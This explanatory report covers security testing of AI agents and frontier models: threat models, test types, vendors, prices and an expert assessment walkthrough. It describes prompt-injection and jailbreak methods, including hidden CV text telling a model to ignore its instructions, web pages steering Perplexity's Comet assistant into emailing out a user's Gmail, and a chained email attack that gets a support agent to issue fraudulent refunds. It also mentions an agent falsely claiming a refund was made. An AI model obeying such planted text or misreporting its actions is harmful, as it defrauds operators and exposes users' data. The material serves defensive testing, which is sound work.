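# Security assessment of AI products and frontier models: expert audits, automated scanners and hybrid services

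## What is being tested, and what kinds of security test are there?

Security assessment of an AI system means attacking the system, or examining the company behind it, to find weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A few companies train the most capable models. Far more rent a model and use it to build products such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which are software in which the model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Both kinds of company buy security tests, but the tests are rather different despite their overlapping names.

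An online shop might use an agent to handle its customer service email. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the email, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, then issues a refund or drafts a reply for staff. The agent runs on a model trained by an outside developer, which the shop pays for access over the internet. The shop connected the model to its own mailbox, order records and payment system, partly with components from other suppliers.

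### Where the support agent can fail

The model gets most of the attention. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and resist manipulation, but the training only partly works. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attackers succeeded against all 13. Newer models do better. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for this kind of attack. A benchmark score can help the shop choose which model to rent, but the shop cannot fix the model's weaknesses.

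The next part to test is the text around the model. The shop writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about tone, policy and limits. For each email, the software sends the model this prompt along with the customer's message, the order record and perhaps some passages from a help library. Engineers call the step that fetches this material retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and it can go wrong before the model writes anything. For example, a search for one customer's order might also return a stranger's address. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards, treats that as a failure even if the model does not use the address, because the data has already crossed a boundary that should have stopped it.

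A mistake with the refund tool can lose the shop money. The shop might write in the system prompt that a human must approve any refund above £50, but an attacker who can influence the model can get it to ignore that rule. This is why OWASP warns against relying on controls that exist only in a prompt. A limit in the payment code applies whatever the model outputs. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by NVISO, a firm that sells security tests, describes an attack on a demonstration chatbot with three tools, for weather, company documents and email. The test user had permission to use only the weather tool, but the only control was a note telling the model the user's role. An automated attacker, posing as a new arrival in procurement, asked for a spreadsheet of airline contract rates, and the chatbot returned the (fake) file.

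All this sits inside an ordinary web application with a login page, a staff dashboard and a database, and old attacks still work on it. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. The model can also open a new route to an old flaw. If the dashboard displays the agent's draft replies without cleaning them, a malicious script in a draft can run in the browser. OWASP therefore advises testers to combine AI attacks with conventional ones.

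The shop also depends on parts it did not make. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), warns in its catalogue of attacks on AI that a supplier can offer a model with a hidden trigger, and that some triggers survive further training by the buyer. NIST suggests treating any model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage it could do. The shop also has its own infrastructure of servers, access keys and logs. One of OWASP's checks is whether the agent can alter or suppress the logs of its own actions. The model developer's infrastructure, which the shop cannot inspect, holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

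Other lists divide the system differently. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes a scheme from November 2025 with four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. OWASP's advice on agents adds the messages that agents send one another. The exact divisions matter less than the fact that serious failures cross them. For example, a hostile email might lead the model to call the refund tool, which has wider permissions than it needs. Someone testing only the model would record an odd sentence but miss the tool's excessive permissions.

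### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The model reads everything as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell the shop's policy from a stranger's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and has no separate category for instructions.

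In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model complies.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing data to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. Nobody has an equivalent defence against prompt injection in language models, and there may never be one, so David C thinks it is dangerous to compare the two. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, but blocking particular phrases helps little because an attacker can rephrase.

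The support agent is hard to secure because anyone with its address can write to it. NIST calls an attack through such input agent hijacking, and lists emails and websites among the possible routes. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the agent's refund tool. A workable compromise for the shop would be a tool that can refund only the sender's own order, only to the original card, and only up to a limit set in code.

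A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. For example, a developer might instruct an AI homework tutor to give hints but never answers. A pupil jailbreaks the tutor by getting it to write a short play in which an owl reads the answer aloud.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking; Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that he kept seeing the first term used for the second. NIST's vocabulary does not separate them cleanly either. It classes jailbreaks as direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, but that category also includes a form of prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a document or message that the system later reads. The distinction is worth keeping because the victims differ. The pupil with the owl gets something the tutor's developer wanted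 to withhold, while the dishonest candidate works against the recruiter who is using the system. The support agent is harder to classify, since the customer who sends the email is also, in a sense, its user. A tester can settle the matter by checking whether the agent did anything the sender had no right to.

### Why one run proves little

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can confirm a fix by rerunning the failed test. Language models generally pick each token partly at random, so an attack that has failed several times may succeed on the next attempt, as NVISO notes.

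Attackers have an advantage because they can repeat an attack that rarely works. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail for a tester who tries it once, but somebody who sends it in a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

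Measured results don't follow the formula exactly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, about 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. The slower rise suggests that some attacks often work on a given system while others almost never do, so testers need to try different attacks as well as repeat them.

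All 200 attempts failed against the same model in a constrained coding environment. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, therefore applies to the whole configuration tested, and the shop cannot rely on a rate measured elsewhere. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, to run each test several times, and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also tells them to test long conversations as well as single messages, because a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

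Testing with old attacks can also make a new model look more secure than it is. In work that NIST published in January 2025, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted hijacking attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor did. When the testers wrote new attacks for that model, the attack success rate rose sharply.

### Six tests and the questions they answer

| Test | Question it answers | For the support agent |
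|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system show weaknesses that somebody has already catalogued? | Software sends a stock of known attack emails and checks the servers for outdated components. |
| Penetration test | Can skilled attackers get in within the agreed limits, and how far? | Specialists try to obtain a refund for an order that does not exist. |
| Red team exercise | Would the organisation notice and stop an attacker with a definite goal? | A team goes after the customer list by whatever route looks easiest. |
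| Audit | Do the company's practices match its claims or a standard? | A reviewer checks whether staff really approve large refunds, as the policy requires. |
| Capability evaluation | What could the model do for someone who got the most out of it? | The model's developer, not the shop, finds out whether it could help with a cyberattack. |
| Bug bounty | What do outsiders find when the company pays for valid reports? | A researcher shows that one customer can read another's order and collects a reward. |

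Scans are easy to repeat, and UK government guidance recommends running them at regular intervals during development. It describes the tools as looking for evidence of known vulnerabilities. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the shop's refund logic has no flaws of its own.

Penetration testing has no single official definition. NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry lists seven, from different government publications. According to the most informative one, testers usually look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one alone. In the support agent, a search flaw that reveals other people's order numbers and a refund tool that accepts any order number might each look minor, but together they let a stranger redirect money.

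"Red team" causes the most confusion because it has several meanings. In the older sense, still found in NIST's *red team exercise* entry, the team simulates an adversary trying to compromise an organisation's mission, and the exercise tests the defenders as much as the software. 7ASecurity, which sells penetration tests, uses that sense in *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), describing penetration testing as a search for every possible vulnerability and red teaming as a targeted attack on a client's detection and response. But NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. This kind of exercise does not test defenders' alertness. In 2023, CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a Georgetown University research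 centre, described a narrower usage, in which red teaming meant little more than typing clever prompts.

So a shop that orders "AI red teaming" might receive a few thousand automated prompts, a week of specialists' time, or a study of whether the agent can be rude. Sellers use other names loosely too. NetSPI's *Penetration Testing* says that companies sell scans as penetration tests. NetSPI sells penetration tests and has an interest in saying so, but the terms it suggests are sensible. A "scan" or "health check" lists possible weaknesses, a "vulnerability assessment" adds manual verification, and only a "penetration test" includes safe exploitation. Not everyone uses these terms the same way, and NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* page explains penetration testing by comparing it to a health check at the doctor's. It is therefore better for a buyer to ask what the testers will do than to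 rely on the name of the service.

The buyer should also ask which attacker the test imitates. CSET compares the choice to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A team with lockpicks tests the doors, while a team with personnel files tests whether staff will open the vault for a plausible stranger. A threat model describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the circumstances of an attack. If the shop worries about fraudulent refunds but the testers spend their week on offensive language, an accurate report that finds no problems will still be nearly useless to the shop.

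### A product and a frontier developer

For the shop, the test covers one product in one configuration. The subject is different for a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine such a company as a whole, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and the way it makes safety decisions. A model can cause harm or be stolen before any customer uses it, so tests of the public product miss part of the risk. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, which gives them a stake in the proposal, but the argument about unreleased models doesn't depend on who makes it.

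Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. Their audits combine both, with deep access to non-public information, and they grade the results by how much confidence each can support. They exclude companies that only deploy other people's models, but they count a firm as a developer if it significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities. Adding tools can be enough, though a shop that connects another company's model to its refund system would hardly qualify.

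They also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. An audit of the model's developer doesn't depend on an audit of the downstream company, so the developer could pass the strictest audit available even if the shop's payment code accepts a refund of any size.

### How much the tester may see

Testers have one of three levels of access. A black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs, a grey-box tester also gets some internal information, and a white-box tester gets all the relevant information. But "internal" means different things for a product and for a model.

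*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), written for people who investigate AI incidents, defines grey-box access in a way that suits the support agent, as access to logs, system prompts, retrieval stores and records of tool calls, but not model weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the same term for a partial view inside the model, such as its internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. By the first definition, even the shop has only grey-box access to its agent. A "white-box" test of the agent will normally mean that the testers can read all of the shop's code and settings, but neither they nor the shop can see inside the rented model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that no single party sees the whole of a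 complex AI system, since internal teams have the deepest technical access but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

Limited access causes false negatives, which are real flaws that the tester does not report. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards on a public model can hide dangerous capabilities from an evaluator. The same problem applies to the shop. OWASP recommends querying the search index directly with different users' credentials and sending crafted requests straight to the system that authorises tool calls, bypassing the model, but a black-box tester can do neither. If the model refuses every hostile email during the test, the tester will not learn that the payment system would have accepted any refund request.

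## Who sells these tests, who buys them and what do they cost?

The online shop could download free software and use it to attack its own support agent in an afternoon, or pay specialists around $20,000 to attack the agent for a week or two. Frontier developers use some of the same suppliers, but they also commission assessments costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would make no sense for a shop.

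### Who sells what, and to whom

Security consultancies provide specialists for an agreed period, then deliver a written report. Many tested websites and networks for years before they added AI. Schellman's *AI Red Teaming* service, which the firm lists under penetration testing, looks for prompt injection, data leakage and unintended behaviour. A smaller consultancy, djinn six, tests agents that run on Amazon's cloud. According to the *djinn six* listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's catalogue of business software and services, customers get a ranked list of findings, a plan for fixing them and compliance evidence. The evidence matters to companies whose customers or regulators want proof that an outsider tested the product.

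Vendors such as Enkrypt AI, Mindgard and SPLX rent out automated scanning platforms. The customer connects the platform to its agent, the platform sends attacks, and a dashboard lists the ones that worked. On its price page, *Secure your Agents in Production*, Enkrypt AI recommends its cheapest paid plan to startups with a single agent and its enterprise plan to large or regulated organisations. Several scanning vendors also sell guardrails, which are filters that block suspicious inputs and outputs while the agent is running.

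Open-source projects offer free tools, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. The online directory Agent Security Index compares ten of them in *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Promptfoo attacks a finished application and fits into the automatic checks that developers run on each new version. NVIDIA's garak probes a model for jailbreaks, injection and leakage. Microsoft's PyRIT is for security teams that want to write their own attacks, including ones that unfold over several messages. Users must interpret the results themselves, so these tools suit companies that already employ engineers who can do so.

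Crowdsourced testing companies keep a pool of outside researchers and assign them to customers' systems. Synack's 2026 price guide, *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?*, describes a service in which software called Sara continuously explores the system and researchers from the pool confirm each exploitable finding before the customer sees it. Cobalt's customers buy credits in advance and spend them on tests during the year. Both arrangements appeal to companies that have many systems to test and want a single budget.

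AI developers have started selling tests too. In February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, and in March OpenAI gave more customers access to Codex Security, an agent that looks for flaws in software repositories. These products inspect code, so they might find that the shop's payment system has no refund limit, but they do not send the support agent a hostile email. OpenAI is adding that kind of test by buying Promptfoo, whose attacks it plans to build into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run agents (OpenAI, 2026).

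Frontier developers ask specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research and the non-profit METR to assess their models, often before release. A few sellers serve both frontier developers and companies building AI products. Gray Swan, for example, addresses its price page, *Free to Start, Built to Scale*, to startups building their first agent and to labs developing frontier models. Brundage and colleagues list law firms, accounting firms and penetration testers as other possible providers of frontier audits. They also report that most outside assessments of AI developers take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. This makes it hard to know what developers pay.

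### What the tests cost

Prices for product testing are almost as hard to find. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compared in November 2026, only Enkrypt AI published prices. Its website leaves the enterprise price to negotiation, but the *Enkrypt AI* listing on AWS Marketplace gives one.

The other figures in the table are estimates. Synack compiled its ranges from pricing guides for the US market, and they cover conventional penetration tests, not AI ones. Forrester, an analyst firm that sells research to corporate buyers, gives a range for AI red teaming in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*. The estimates for frontier audits come from Brundage and colleagues.

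| What the buyer gets | Price | Unit | Kind of figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source scanner, run by the user | $0 | Up to 10,000 requests a month | Seller's list price | Promptfoo, November 2026 |
| Scanning platform for one agent | $149 | Month | Seller's list price | Enkrypt AI, November 2026 |
| Scanning platform for several agents | $1,499 | Month | Seller's list price | Enkrypt AI, November 2026 |
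| Scanning platform for an enterprise | $25,000 plus extra usage | 12 months | Seller's list price | AWS Marketplace, undated |
| Conventional penetration test of a web application | $5,000–$30,000 | Test | Seller's estimate | Synack, 2026 |
| Conventional red team exercise | $30,000–$150,000 or more | Exercise | Seller's estimate | Synack, 2026 |
| Continuous penetration testing | $20,000–$100,000 or more | Year | Seller's estimate | Synack, 2026 |
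| AI red teaming, from basic automated testing to the full system | $25,000–$200,000 | Not stated, probably one engagement | Analyst's estimate | Forrester, 2025 |
| Frontier audit with limited assurance | $300,000–$600,000 | Engagement of weeks to a few months | Proponents' estimate | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Frontier audit with moderate assurance | $1 million or more | Engagement of several months | Proponents' estimate | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
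| Frontier audit with high or very high assurance | Several million dollars | Year | Proponents' estimate | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |

Enkrypt AI's $149 monthly plan starts with 5,000 credits, enough for one full red team assessment, and its $1,499 plan starts with enough for two. The $149 plan adds 250 credits a month, but unused credits roll over only up to twice the monthly allowance, so the monthly credits never add up to a second assessment. The monthly credits on the $1,499 plan never add up to another full assessment either. Customers on either plan can buy more credits.

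Other vendors use different units. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a free allowance of "probes", each of which is one request to the system under test. DeepKeep's AWS Marketplace listing offers packages of "executions", each a run of one simulated attack. Protectt.ai includes two agent scans a month and then bills for each type of attack, according to AWS Marketplace's *Protectt.ai* listing. These units can't be converted into one another, so a buyer has to ask each vendor to price the same test.

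A list price can also be meaningless. The AWS Marketplace listing *Protect AI The Platform for AI and ML Security* offers a year of red teaming for $1.00, which is almost certainly a placeholder for a privately negotiated price.

The estimates are less trustworthy than the list prices. Synack sells yearly subscriptions, so it has a reason to make one-off tests look like poor value. It also argues that an average test, at $18,300, returns 200 to 400 times its cost by preventing an average data breach, at $4.88 million. That assumes the breach would otherwise have happened. On the same figures, the test pays for itself if it has about a 0.4% chance of preventing such a breach. A breach at a small company would probably cost less than the average, so the test would need a higher chance of preventing it to pay for itself.

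Forrester's article does not break down its range. Brundage and colleagues give their range "with very high uncertainty". The two most expensive kinds of audit in their scheme do not exist yet, and they describe the first as very difficult today and the second as infeasible.

### What makes a test expensive

Most of the cost of an expert-led test is people's time. Synack says a senior tester at a specialist firm costs $1,200 to $3,000 a day. At those rates, the average test price of $18,300 pays for 6 to 15 days, and $5,000 pays for 2 to 4. Synack says the four largest accounting firms charge two to three times as much as specialist firms for comparable work, partly because of overheads and brand. Synack competes with them, but its warning that clients may not get the tester they think they are paying for is worth heeding.

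The number of days testers need depends largely on what the system is connected to. Synack notes that a small programming interface with 15 endpoints (the addresses at which other software can call it) costs far less to test than one with more than 200 and several levels of access. Adding tools and data sources to an AI agent similarly increases the work. The shop's agent reads emails, order records and a help library, any of which might contain hostile text, and it has one tool worth abusing, the refund. Testers therefore have three combinations of source and tool to try. If the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, they have six.

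A shop that gives testers its documentation and some test accounts usually saves money, because they spend fewer paid days working out how the system works. Synack says black-box tests typically take longer and cost more than white-box ones for this reason. For a frontier developer, however, deeper access is expensive. The auditors may need secured devices or supervised rooms, the developer's staff have to be interviewed, and few people are qualified to examine a model's internals. This is part of why Brundage and colleagues' estimates rise so steeply.

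Computing costs matter more for automated tests. Each probe runs the model behind the shop's agent, and the shop pays its model supplier for each run. The scanner may also need one model to write attacks and another to judge the replies, which is Promptfoo's reason for capping free use. An attack spread over ten messages uses ten probes. If the shop repeats each such attack 20 times, as it should when results vary between runs, 50 attacks will use up the month's free allowance. Brundage and colleagues think automation could lower the cost of frontier audits, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise.

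Reports and retests can add substantially to the quoted price. A test that has to satisfy a formal standard, such as the one for companies that handle card payments, costs more because the testers must document more. Synack gives the example of a $10,000 test with a $3,000 charge for each retest. A client who fixes the problems in two stages, with a retest after each, pays $16,000.

### Why the prices are not for the same thing

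Enkrypt AI will send hostile messages to the support agent for $149, but it will not check whether an employee can approve their own refunds in the staff dashboard. A $15,000 conventional penetration test might well find that flaw without sending the model a hostile email. A $100,000 red team exercise may bypass the agent entirely, and a frontier audit does not cover the shop's own code.

It would also be wasteful to pay a specialist $2,000 a day to send the same attack 200 times when software can do it overnight.

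Even within AI red teaming, cheaper and more expensive tests can cover different parts of the system. Forrester warns that servers, programming interfaces and the software that builds and releases new versions often go untested because of the cost, although attackers still target them. This difference in coverage probably explains much of the gap between Forrester's $25,000 and $200,000 figures. The shop could pay $25,000 for a test with thousands of well-designed prompts and still have an administrator's password exposed in a public file.

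### Larger companies are buying the testers

Larger companies have bought or agreed to buy several of the independent vendors. Palo Alto Networks, one of the biggest security companies, completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. Zscaler, which sells secure access to company networks, announced in November 2025 that it was buying SPLX. In August 2026 Anaconda, a distributor of software for data scientists, announced a deal to buy Enkrypt AI. Agent Security Index lists SPLX and Enkrypt AI under their new owners.

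OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo. Neither company disclosed the price. Kovacs reported in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and was valued at $86 million after its 2025 funding round. It had 23 employees, and its founders said more than 350,000 developers had used its tool. By November 2026, Agent Security Index described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, so the deal appears to have closed.

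CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Dreadnode at the start of November and expects to complete it by the end of January 2027. On 9 November, Agent Security Index listed the deal as not yet closed. In *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, Otto (2026) cites a reported price of $95 million and says Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents.

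Later that month CrowdStrike also agreed to buy Zscaler, for $43.9 billion in shares. *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the deal is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028. If both deals go through, SPLX and Dreadnode will have the same owner, and customers who use the two for independent second opinions will have to replace one of them.

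Any list of sellers goes out of date quickly. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* project publishes an overview of the market, but its second-quarter 2026 edition predates the deals for Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode.

### When the tester's owner makes the model

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to test products built on OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. The Next Web reported that, according to Promptfoo's website, its users included teams at Anthropic and Google. The newsletter TinyFish argued that developers had adopted Promptfoo because it belonged to nobody, and that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial product.

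The results could become biased even if nobody cheats. Promptfoo's staff decide which new attacks to write first, and they now work for OpenAI, which would rather see some models do badly than others. OpenAI could also train its models against the tool's attacks before anyone else sees them, which would improve their scores without making them much harder to attack in other ways. The judge, which is the rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, could be another source of bias. TinyFish pointed out that Promptfoo's default judge already ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. A judge with the same blind spots as the model under test could pass replies it should fail.

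When they announced the sale, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a diverse range of models and providers. OpenAI also said it would keep building the open-source project. Eight months later, the code still had its permissive licence, the free allowance was still 10,000 probes a month, and the project had published a new version on 25 October.

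So far the owners have kept their promise to continue the tool, which is the easiest promise to check. It does not guarantee that the attacks will stay equally hard on every model. The open code helps, because outsiders can read the attacks and replace the judge. They could also start a rival version, though TinyFish doubted that the project's 248 contributors would follow. Some attacks depend on models that write and grade them on demand, so a rival would also need to pay for that computing.

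*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, says the danger is that buyers may stop trusting Promptfoo, since the product still works with other developers' models. That seems right for now. The case against Promptfoo rests on OpenAI's incentives. A worried buyer can check the tool by running the same attacks on two developers' models and having a person read a sample of the verdicts.

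Sacra suggests that companies using several models may switch to neutral alternatives such as Protect AI or SPLX. A testing company's owner has a reason to report too few flaws if it also makes models. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which own Protect AI and SPLX, do not compete with OpenAI in selling frontier models, but they sell security products. A company that sells both tests and protection has a reason to report too many flaws, because it gains when its test finds problems that its own filter can block. Enkrypt AI openly connects the two in its AWS Marketplace listing, which calls red teaming "ineffective" without the ability to remove the threats it finds. Enkrypt AI's platform supplies both the red teaming and the guardrails.

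Some of the other free tools have the same problem. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent, which maintain three of the best-known ones, also develop models. Two exceptions are AgentDojo, a research benchmark from the university ETH Zurich, and Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Independently owned testers can still have conflicts of interest, because the company under test usually chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access to the models. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist could easily exceed that with one contract. Many of the people qualified to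 do the work also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the developer they audit, and called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the developer.

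## What happens in an expert-led assessment of an AI product?

In an expert-led assessment of the online shop's support agent, hired specialists choose the attacks, check their findings and write the report within an agreed number of days. Immunebytes' *LLM Integration Audit*, a page from a small security firm, gives one to three weeks as the typical length. If the shop prepares badly, the specialists will spend the first few days waiting for passwords.

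### Scope, rules and threat model

The shop starts by listing what the testers may attack. According to Bishop Fox, a consultancy, an AI penetration test covers the model and whatever supports it. For the support agent, that means the mailbox, help library, order lookup, refund tool and staff dashboard. The testers estimate how many days the work will take, and they should object if the list omits something important, such as a payment system that another team runs.

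Both sides then agree on the rules of engagement: when the testers may attack, how many emails they may send, what they do if they find a real customer's data, and whom they call if something breaks. Some of the attacks will pass through other companies' systems. CodeIT, a small firm that sells these audits, limits them to what the platform or model provider permits, so the shop should check its contracts before the testers start.

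Next, the testers and the shop agree on the threat model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the possible harm and working back to how someone could cause it. The paper comes from Microsoft, whose internal red team tests the company's own AI products. The shop might worry most about false refunds, leaked addresses and malicious links in the agent's replies. The testers then decide which routes to those harms are worth testing, using facts about the business that only the shop can supply, such as the largest refund that can go out without the finance team checking it.

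### Access and a map of the system

The shop should give the testers a separate copy of the system, connected to a test mailbox and a payment system that moves no real money. The testers also need the code, the system prompt, the tool settings, a staff account and at least two customer accounts with their own orders. With two customer accounts, they can check, without touching a real person's data, whether one customer can reach another's order. The testers have to judge whether the copy is close enough to the live system.

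The experts then trace how text from strangers reaches the model and what the model can do after reading it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes this step in an assessment of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an AI assistant. The testers divided the system into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history created paths between the zones, which an attacker might use to take private data from websites where the user had logged in.

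The testers would also mark on the support agent's map whose permissions each tool uses. The order lookup probably runs under an account that can read every order, regardless of who sent the email. An engineer who knows the system should check the map, since the shop's diagrams may be out of date.

### Attack and verification

The Comet testers built web pages that attacked anyone who asked the assistant for a summary. One page was disguised as a check against automated abuse. It directed the assistant to a second page, which redirected to the user's Gmail account. The assistant then copied the emails and sent them to the attacker. Another page contained a fake message from the user. Trail of Bits describes four such techniques, which the testers used alone or together in five working attacks.

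The support agent's testers would work similarly, sending emails that look like ordinary complaints and revising them based on what the agent does. They would also bypass the model and send requests straight to the lookup and refund tools to see what those accept. The specialists decide when to switch approaches. The shop needs someone available to reset test data, retrieve logs and answer questions.

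Testers verify a surprising reply before reporting it as a finding. For example, the agent may write that it has issued a refund when it never called the tool, so the testers check the payment log. They also repeat the attack to estimate how often it works. Small changes to the text can determine whether an attack succeeds. One of the Comet attacks used a fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Testers therefore need to save the exact text of each attack along with the result.

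### How three small flaws make one serious finding

Suppose the testers find three weaknesses in the support agent. First, about one time in 50, the agent treats a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction. This looks minor if it only produces a strange reply. Second, the order lookup will give the agent any customer's order. Customers cannot call the lookup, so the testers might record this as an internal tool with too much access. Third, the refund tool will refund any order to any card the agent specifies. Only the agent can call this tool, though, and its system prompt includes an instruction to follow the refund policy.

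Together, these weaknesses let a stranger steal money by sending an email that gets the agent to look up someone else's order and refund it to the stranger's card. The testers run the whole sequence on the copy and save the email, the tool calls and the payment log entry.

Three separate low-severity reports would understate the problem because each low rating assumes that another control works. A stranger can steer the agent and an email can override its policy, yet the lookup seems safe because only the agent can call it, and the refund tool seems safe because the agent follows the policy. The low success rate gives little protection, since an attacker who sends 500 emails can expect about ten refunds. The reports might also go to different teams, and each team could reasonably give its own report low priority.

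The combined finding also shows that the shop should fix the payment code first. If that code sends refunds only to the original card, this theft fails however the email is worded. The shop should still narrow the lookup, because another email might get the agent to put a stranger's address in its reply.

### Severity, report and retest

Testers usually rate a finding by how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to exploit. The shop can tell them how much money is at stake, but it shouldn't choose the rating. Rating rules differ between firms. Immunebytes rates a flaw as critical if an application runs the model's calls without checking them first, so it might give the refund tool its top rating even without the other two flaws.

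For each finding, a useful report explains what is wrong, how to reproduce it, what an attacker would gain and how to fix it. The shop should check the draft for factual mistakes, then assign each finding to somebody with the authority to fix it. If it decides not to fix a finding, it should write down why.

For the retest, the shop supplies the new code and explains what it changed. The specialists then repeat the original attacks and try variations, because a filter that blocks one particular email does little to fix the problem. Hacken, another firm that audits AI systems, includes a free retest.

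### Two firms review the same AI feature

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, hired two firms to assess the app's feature for summarising a user's messages, and both firms published their reports. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but a language model needs the unencrypted text to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to keep out even the computer's owner. Before the app sends any messages, it checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the software running there.

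*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the consultancy Trail of Bits. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of another consultancy, NCC Group. Both firms did most of their work before WhatsApp launched Private Processing.

| | Hess and colleagues, Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues, NCC Group |
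|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days, or 23 working weeks |
| Access | Full source code, documents and deployed machines | Mainly source code, with some tests in development environments |
| Prompt injection by users | Out of scope | In scope |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| After retesting | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risks accepted by Meta |

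Trail of Bits spent two of its 12 weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. Few of its findings concerned the model's behavior. One of the most serious was that the fingerprint did not cover a settings file that the protected machine loaded at startup. A malicious Meta employee could have used that file to run another program and read users' messages without changing the fingerprint. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with short values made of harmless characters.

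Another finding shows how a minor weakness can contribute to a serious attack. The app repeatedly accepted the same proof of a machine's identity, so an employee who broke into one protected machine could have impersonated it from then on. Hess and colleagues describe an attacker who buys a processor of the same type and breaks into it with a special memory device. The app could have refused machines with such devices but did not. Hess and colleagues rated this omission only informational, as part of a separate finding.

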